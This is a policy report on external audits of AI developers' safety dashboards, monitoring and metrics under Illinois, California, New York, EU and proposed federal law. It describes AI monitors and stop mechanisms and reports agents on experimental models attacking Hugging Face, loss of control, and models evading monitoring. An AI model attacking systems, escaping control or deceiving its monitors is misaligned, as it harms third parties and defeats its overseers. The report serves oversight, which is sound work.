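# Mandatory external review of AI developers' safety metrics and monitoring, and reporting to legislators

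## What safety dashboards are and what an external review would examine

A safety dashboard is an internal display that collects an artificial intelligence developer's measurements of how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work. The people who read it decide whether a model can continue training, whether staff can use it, and whether to release it to the public. Part of the display shows safety metrics, which are quantities the developer defines and tracks to judge risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability or the number of confirmed incidents in a month. The rest comes from monitoring tools, which are software or staffed processes that observe models in use and flag behavior for review.

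This report covers the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies measure and monitor their own models, and outsiders mostly see the results the companies choose to release. That arrangement came into question in July 2026, when agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, members of Congress were debating a bill that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

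Most laws and bills on the subject address the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. An outsider's claim to see the dashboard can only be inferred from them. If a company promises to monitor its agents, nobody can check that it does so without looking at the monitoring.

### What developers measure and what they publish

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to address Californian and European law, sets three tiers of capability each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A model reaches the top tier for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before release, the company runs automated tests and compares the scores with thresholds it set beforehand.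 It calls the tests proxies because a high score suggests, but does not prove, that a model has reached a tier. A model may also do better in the world than in the test, so OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider who wants to check it may find no single number that determined it.

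Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model work. Testers send it harmful requests and count the refusals, or try to persuade it to comply, which is known as red-teaming. The refusal rate is simple to compute, but it is easy to misread. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that Anthropic published a warning in November 2026 that single-prompt tests can miss a model that refuses at first but complies after the user rephrases the request a few times.

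Monitoring covers models in use, including those never released to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, the company contains models in sealed-off computing environments during research, watches their behaviour closely during internal use, and looks for misuse at scale after release. Other models do most of the monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate AI model reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags anything suspicious for human reviewers to judge. "Offline" means that this happens after the agent has acted.

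Developers also count incidents. The law requires them to report some of these, called critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model. Developers track progress on their own commitments too. OpenAI has promised to reassess its governance framework at least every twelve months, and to decide every six months whether its report on its most capable models needs an update. A dashboard could show whether OpenAI has missed either deadline.

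The public sees a little of this. The most exact figure OpenAI has released is probably 35 seconds, the longest time that can pass between an order to stop a research job and the end of the model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the central service that handles these orders, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research computers. Each research job receives an identifying number, and the software that produces the model's output uses that number to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring tool sends its number to Control Room, which then refuses every further request for that job. OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer and says it is working to bring the delay to zero.

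Two more published figures measure how well the monitors work. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts it constructs to contain the kind of harm a hostile model might do. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers both figures too limited for an outsider to judge the system. Anthropic's figure leaves out how many flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person, and OpenAI's means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

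Developers mostly keep the material behind these figures internal: the transcripts, the filters, the reviewers' verdicts and the share of activity that the monitors cover. Outsiders have begun to get access to some of it. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four outside organisations as embedded assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring systems among the things they will evaluate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation, which includes source code, training data and conversations with engineers. But their access is limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal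 Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance.

### From log to decision

The number of confirmed incidents in a month, for example, looks like the simplest metric on any dashboard. OpenAI's published documents describe most of the steps needed to produce it, and the rest can be inferred from what any count requires.

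Monitoring begins with a log of the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the sites it contacted. The first possible error is that the log is missing or that no monitor reads it. GovAI addresses this in its first recommendation, which asks companies to report the fraction of model output they monitor in each type of deployment. The agent can also cause errors. OpenAI gives a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems as an example of the middle tier for loss of control.

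A monitor then flags some transcripts, filters remove some of those, and human reviewers look at the rest. Reviewers with a long queue and a product waiting for release have reason to clear cases quickly.

Next, someone has to decide whether a confirmed case is an incident. OpenAI's incident response plan has procedures for deciding whether an event qualifies and how severe it is, and its staff separately determine whether the law requires the company to report it. The decision depends largely on how "incident" is defined. If an agent contacts a website without permission but does no damage, that might count as an incident, a near miss or a software fault. The people who choose the label work for the company that will have to disclose the result.

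The calculation can also mislead, starting with the choice of unit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose allegations no court has yet tested, describes the attack on Hugging Face as the coordinated work of hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. A company could count that as one incident or as hundreds. In the same case, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while the attorney general's press statement, according to Reuters, refers to 80 known incidents. A company's own tally might not match either figure, depending on the unit it chose.

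The trend on a dashboard also depends on whether it shows the number of incidents or the rate. Suppose a company confirms 40 incidents in one million agent sessions in the spring and 60 in three million in the summer. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen from 40 per million to 20. Both figures are accurate, and a manager can display either. Better monitoring would raise both even if the models behaved the same, so a company can improve its record by monitoring less thoroughly.

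A threshold sets the level at which a figure becomes a reason to act, but a reviewer has very little to enforce if crossing it has no stated consequence. Incidents involve two thresholds. One determines whether the company must report a particular event. The other would determine how many incidents are too many, and OpenAI's governance framework contains no such number. xAI's framework also has a gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the advocacy group grades developers, credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but criticised it for not specifying how a breach would lead to any protective step.

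At the display stage, someone chooses the time window, how much to round and which figures appear side by side. A monthly average can hide one very bad day. Late entries matter as much. Reuters notes that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If the internal record lags in the same way, executives would still see reassuring figures weeks after an incident.

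Control Room handles fast decisions, in which a job stops when a monitor orders it to. Decisions about release and safeguards are slower. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and broader safety protocol, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leadership's role is the most obvious point at which commercial pressure could influence the outcome, because leadership can receive accurate metrics and sound advice and still reject the advice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to take that power away from its leadership.

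### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask whether a number on a dashboard is right, whether the company acted on it as promised, and whether the metric and its threshold are good enough to control the risk. The answers can differ for the same number, and OpenAI's 35-second figure is an example.

A reviewer could check the number by sending stop orders to a sample of running jobs and timing how long they take to stop. The reviewer could also check whether the company follows the rules it has set for the system. According to Raj, every research job that involves agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The reviewer could pull a list of jobs, look for their safety cases, and see whether staff followed up the monitor's warnings. Judging how thorough the safety cases should be is harder, since OpenAI's *Towards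 safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

The 35-second figure looks weakest on adequacy. The clock starts when the stop order arrives, so the figure leaves out the time it takes anyone to notice that something is wrong. In July, according to the California complaint's account of what OpenAI said, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Control Room did not yet guard against that sort of event, but a 35-second stop would not have helped during the days when nobody gave the order. GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. A review confined to accuracy and compliance could find no fault with the 35-second figure without ever mentioning that delay.

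A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires, which normally involves checking some numbers. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, seems to call for the second kind. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A company with a lax framework can pass a compliance audit by following it, and only an adequacy assessment would catch the problem. But the assessor needs a standard of "good enough", and the field has not agreed on one. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard even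 for what a rigorous audit involves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify what companies claim and to judge their practice against their own policies, regulation and industry best practice. They also define four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, so finding that a number is right only means that it matches the records the company provided. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Reviewers also need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors primarily need access to people.

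A model evaluation has a narrower scope. Evaluators put questions or scenarios to a model and study its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, on how hard it is to generalize the results beyond the test settings. An evaluation can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether anyone at the company read the alert when the model did so. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that risk arises from software, hardware and management together, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching the public.

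Government inspection differs from all of these in its legal force. An inspector is a public official who can demand entry and records without the company's consent, and the company can be penalized for refusing. In the spring of 2026, federal testing of AI models was voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, operated through agreements that developers chose to enter, according to Hatheway's critical commentary *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Mandatory external review would fall between government inspection and voluntary testing, since private reviewers would do the work but a statute would require the company to let them in.

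### Why legislators are a separate audience

Regulators and prosecutors apply the law to particular companies. When Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he asked a court to order changes and impose penalties, and he will need evidence of specific failures to get them. Legislators write law, fund the agencies that apply it and hold hearings, but they cannot order a company to change or penalize it, so a single company's log is of limited use to them. They need to know whether companies across the industry report honest figures under the duties imposed on them, and whether the thresholds that companies set for themselves are strict enough without further legislation.

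*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers. A law passed too early may fix the wrong rules in place, while one passed too late leaves the public exposed. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, was an attempt to avoid both problems. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies verify the claims, and the evidence informs the next law. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois has an audit duty. If the figures companies disclose are wrong, the next law will still be based on them.

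Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess developers, and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has raised the concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A legislator who receives a favourable summary therefore has to judge the reviewer as well as the developer, usually with less information than a regulator has. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while other outsiders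 may get a summary or a redacted version. A legislature that wants more than the summary would probably have to require it by statute.

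## What enacted laws require

Of the three American states with comprehensive frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit. California and New York require them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but give independent reviewers no right to inspect the developers. The European Union lets a public authority evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do it. Under any of these laws, whether an outsider can see a safety dashboard depends on how broadly words such as "materials" and "information" are interpreted.

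### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law's audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without having to be audited.

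According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state and protections for whistleblowers begin. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days before its audit duty starts. It must then retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

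The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares but probably not the hope of winning next year's contract. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for financial audits, but Krywko found none for AI audits, so at first auditors will have to decide for themselves what the requirement means. No state body licenses or approves the auditors.

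The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties. If the developer departed from them materially, the auditor must describe and explain the departure and give any recommendations for improvement. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of them and given those people enough power to do the job. Finally, it must state who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, what methods they used and what kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The description of the information reviewed may be the most useful item to an outside reader, since it should show whether the auditor examined raw monitoring logs or relied on slides the company had prepared.

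Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A critical audit report carries no penalty by itself, though a finding that the company broke its framework would give the attorney general some evidence for a case. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

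### What the audit covers and what the state receives

The enrolled text, the version sent to the governor, calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the duty to write, publish and follow a framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, the summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state, and a ban on materially false statements about risk. The audit does not cover incident reporting, the disclosure statement or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. Some law firms have described the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, and others as covering the framework duties alone, but neither description exactly matches the text.

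The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. Section 15 separately requires the developer to notify the state of such an incident within 72 hours, but the auditor has no duty to check that it did unless the framework includes a commitment to report on time.

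Section 17 allows a developer to comply with a designated federal law instead of the Illinois one if the federal law requires equivalent audits of "its assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". A lawyer could argue from this that legislators thought their own audit also covered incident reports. But the clause that creates the audit is plainer, and the penalty clause refers back to it.

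Summaries also differ on what the state receives, though the text is clearer on this point. The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If either office asks for access to the report, that version is redacted too. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds of trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other law, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

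The Illinois Act also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state, although it doesn't require anyone to give the state one. The drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold such a report, perhaps after a lawsuit or because a company volunteered it.

The monitoring findings that officials most need are among the most likely to be redacted before the report reaches them. For example, a finding that nobody watches a fifth of a company's agent sessions would be valuable to a regulator, but also to anyone who wanted to misuse those agents, so the company would have a reasonable cybersecurity argument for removing it.

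### How much of the monitoring an auditor could see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The requirement may cover other records, but this has to be inferred and depends on the type of record.

The legal basis for external review is firmest for metric definitions, because the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor can hardly check compliance with a threshold without knowing how the company calculates the score it compares with that threshold. The case for reviewing dashboard data rests mainly on the assessment of internal controls, since the display that executives use to make safety decisions is arguably one of them.

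An auditor's access to monitoring logs depends on what the company has promised in its framework. If the company commits to monitor every internal agent session and review each alert within a day, the auditor needs timestamped logs to check whether it did. If it commits only to "appropriate" monitoring, it could argue that a written description of its process is enough. The Act requires every framework to address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but does not prescribe how much detail to give. Because developers write their own frameworks, they have considerable influence over what their auditors can demand.

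The Act refers to access to "materials" and does not mention interviews. If Chiodo is right that auditors primarily need access to people, this is a serious omission, although an auditor could insist on interviews in the contract. The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring review on its own premises and restricting note-taking or copying. These precautions are understandable for documents about model security, but they make logs hard to audit, because nobody can analyze millions of entries by reading them on a screen. The auditor would have to run its analysis on the developer's computers, probably with the developer's help.

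The Act has no procedure for settling a dispute over access. An auditor could refuse to sign, or state in the methods section that the company withheld certain logs. The attorney general might then argue that the company had not obtained the audit the law requires.

Even with full access, the auditor would mostly be checking compliance. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, but the Act does not set a level of risk that the approach must achieve. The assessment of internal controls leaves a little room for judging quality. A conscientious auditor might use it to point out, for example, that three reviewers cannot read ten thousand alerts a week.

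### Summaries of internal-use risk

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a law that applied only to public releases might not have covered them. Illinois and California both require large developers to tell the state about risks from internal use. In Illinois, they must send the emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of such risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. California's SB 53 has nearly the same rule, but the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

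These summaries are the closest either state comes to requiring regular reports from the dashboard, though they contain much less. Both statutes require companies to summarize their assessments, but neither lists any figures that a summary must include. A company could write that its monitoring had revealed no unacceptable risk, without stating how many sessions it monitored or how many alerts its staff left unread. The phrase "any assessment" also suggests that a company that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send. This is an inference, and a regulator could answer that a framework with such long gaps fails to manage the risk of internal use.

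Officials must keep the Illinois summaries confidential and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The duty to send the summaries is part of Section 10, so an Illinois auditor can compare a summary with the underlying assessment and say whether it was accurate. California has no independent reviewer who can do this, so its officials must largely trust the summary or investigate for themselves.

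The two states also get information from incident reports, but the laws define incidents narrowly. In Illinois, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only if the agents' conduct met those conditions for deception or the damage was catastrophic in scale.

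### California and New York before any audit duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three as "substantially harmonized", and Illinois copied much of its framework section from California. Both states require large developers to publish a framework on the same broad subjects and a transparency report with each new model. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. In California, the developer decides how much outside assessment to arrange and could apparently comply by describing very little assessment.

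An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Without an auditor, nobody outside the company has a routine right under SB 53 to see dashboard data or logs. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes false statements about it, and could then demand internal records as evidence, probably including a dashboard and the definitions of its metrics. But a lawsuit usually follows an incident or a leak, whereas an annual audit might catch a lapse in monitoring before anything went wrong.

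New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office's role could grow, since financial regulators are used to examining the internal records of the firms they supervise. However, the framework and disclosure duties do not by themselves entitle a private reviewer to see a developer's logs.

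### Verifiers without a mandate

In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations to audit AI developers but does not require any developer to hire one. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after misleading statements in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome.

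SB 813 is unusual in referring directly to metrics. It requires each organization applying to be a verifier to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The state could therefore learn how a verifier measures risk, but it would have no right to learn how developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic do. A verifier could see a developer's dashboard only if the developer agreed.

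The law expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still have a reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for this reason, and might also prefer one with a narrow scope.

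The companion law regulates auditors' conduct. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must give the company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the attorney general.

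If "state law" means California law, these rules would not automatically cover an Illinois audit. The same firm might therefore audit the same developer in both states while registered as an auditor in only one.

A September 2026 executive order by Governor Newsom brought forward the publication of the verifier criteria to 1 May 2027 and key work on the registry to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

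### What California's expert group recommended

The same order referred the question of embedded evaluators to the expert group. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists other proposals under consideration. Under one, the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under state law would be verified to a standard that an independent verifier considers adequate. Another would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include events like the attack on Hugging Face.

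The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its main recommendation on standards is that the state, rather than the companies, should set the safety baseline. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, adds that companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

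UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess models continually with sufficient access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas Illinois regulators would receive only what the developer had not redacted. The state's standards would also give verifiers a baseline outside the company's own framework, which they need to judge whether that framework is adequate.

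It is less clear whether the law requires embedded evaluators. The governor's announcement and the press accounts describe continuing verification, but they do not mention a recommendation to station verifiers inside companies. "Ongoing assessments" could involve an office at the developer, regular visits or a remote connection. A reviewer working on site might notice that staff ignore a certain alert, while a remote tester might never learn that the alert exists. "Access to the models" is also narrower than access to the systems and people that monitor them, so a right to see monitoring dashboards would have to come from the state's standards or from more explicit wording in a later statute.

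According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends that the state license verifiers and be able to revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. It recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer hire their own reviewers. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

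None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes from him does not mention audits.

### The European route

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

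Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that a company keeps under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to conduct evaluations on its behalf, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through software interfaces or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, two hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

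Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and other internal procedures. Nothing in the American statutes comes as close to describing the contents of a safety dashboard. A dialogue does not compel the company to produce records, but the office could follow it with a request for information, which does. Such a request could probably cover monitoring logs and metric definitions, provided the Commission can explain why it needs them to assess compliance.

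However, the Commission does not have to evaluate any company in a given year. Illinois will require an annual audit of every large developer, backed by modest penalties, while a developer in Europe faces much larger fines but could go years without an inspection. The European duties also apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

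The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt from external testing if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signatories also give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, including the measurable risk tiers they use to decide whether a model is acceptable.

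The external evaluators study the model, but the Code does not give them a general right to audit the developer's monitoring. An evaluator could discover that a model can disable its own logging but not learn whether the developer's staff would notice. The Commission could ask the developer or appoint an expert to find out.

### Access to dashboards, logs and metrics

The table compares what a reviewer could demand under each law. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from more general wording.

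| Law | Reviewer | Dashboard data | Monitoring logs | Metric definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Probably, as evidence of internal controls (inferred) | Yes if the framework makes specific monitoring promises; otherwise doubtful (inferred) | Yes for capability thresholds (inferred); less certain for other metrics |
| California SB 53 | None; the state receives summaries | No routine right; possible in a lawsuit (inferred) | No routine right; possible in a lawsuit (inferred) | Only what the developer publishes, outside a lawsuit |
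| New York RAISE Act | No independent auditor | No right for a private reviewer | No right for a private reviewer | Only what the developer discloses |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifier or auditor, if the developer hires one | Only by agreement (inferred) | Only by agreement (inferred) | Only by agreement (inferred); the state sees the verifier's own metrics |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or experts it appoints | Probably, if needed to assess compliance (inferred) | Probably, if needed to assess compliance (inferred) | Probably, if needed to assess compliance (inferred) |
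| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators of the model | No general right (inferred) | No general right (inferred) | The AI Office receives the risk tiers; evaluators have no general right to other metrics (inferred) |

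## What pending and abandoned bills would require

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require an outsider to judge whether a developer's monitoring is good enough to control the risk, which no American law yet does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and by November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

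The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set duties according to a company's size. A "large frontier developer", which took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its protections are adequate. A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would have neither duty. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

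### The annual compliance audit

Much of the federal bill's audit clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, and under both the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. But the federal bill would give the auditor wider access, adding "records, personnel, systems" to the "materials" that the Illinois law covers. An auditor could therefore interview the people who review alerts and presumably run queries on the monitoring software.

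The federal audit would cover only the framework, though, whereas an Illinois auditor also checks transparency reports and the summaries of internal-use risk. The federal fines would be heavier, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If an auditor found that a company had ignored one of its monitoring commitments for 90 days, the government could seek up to $90 million.

The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the auditor's full report. One clause gives them access to a redacted version. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The second clause seems to cover audit reports. If so, the first adds little for the Under Secretary.

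### Continuing assessment of the largest developers

The IVO would assess the developer's framework, its governance, its "risk-monitoring" and how it mitigates the risks it detects. An IVO could hardly assess risk-monitoring without seeing what the monitors cover, what they flag and what reaches executives, though the bill does not mention dashboards. The assessment would also cover internal use, so it would have applied to the experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

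On request, a developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access, so the government could expect to learn from it if a company withheld its logs.

To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its metrics and methods, how it would check that developers fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. These requirements would be hard to meet while audit standards remain unsettled. An earlier version, the June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have had the Center for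 AI Standards and Innovation run the IVO system, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. Even if an IVO received its license the next day, developers would have until August 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license, so if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

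### From report to response

An IVO would file regular reports, and supplemental ones when it determined that an earlier finding, recommendation or company statement no longer held.

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | At least every 6 months | Within 7 days of the IVO's determination |
| Developer describes its response to the IVO | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
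| IVO gives its opinion of the response | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
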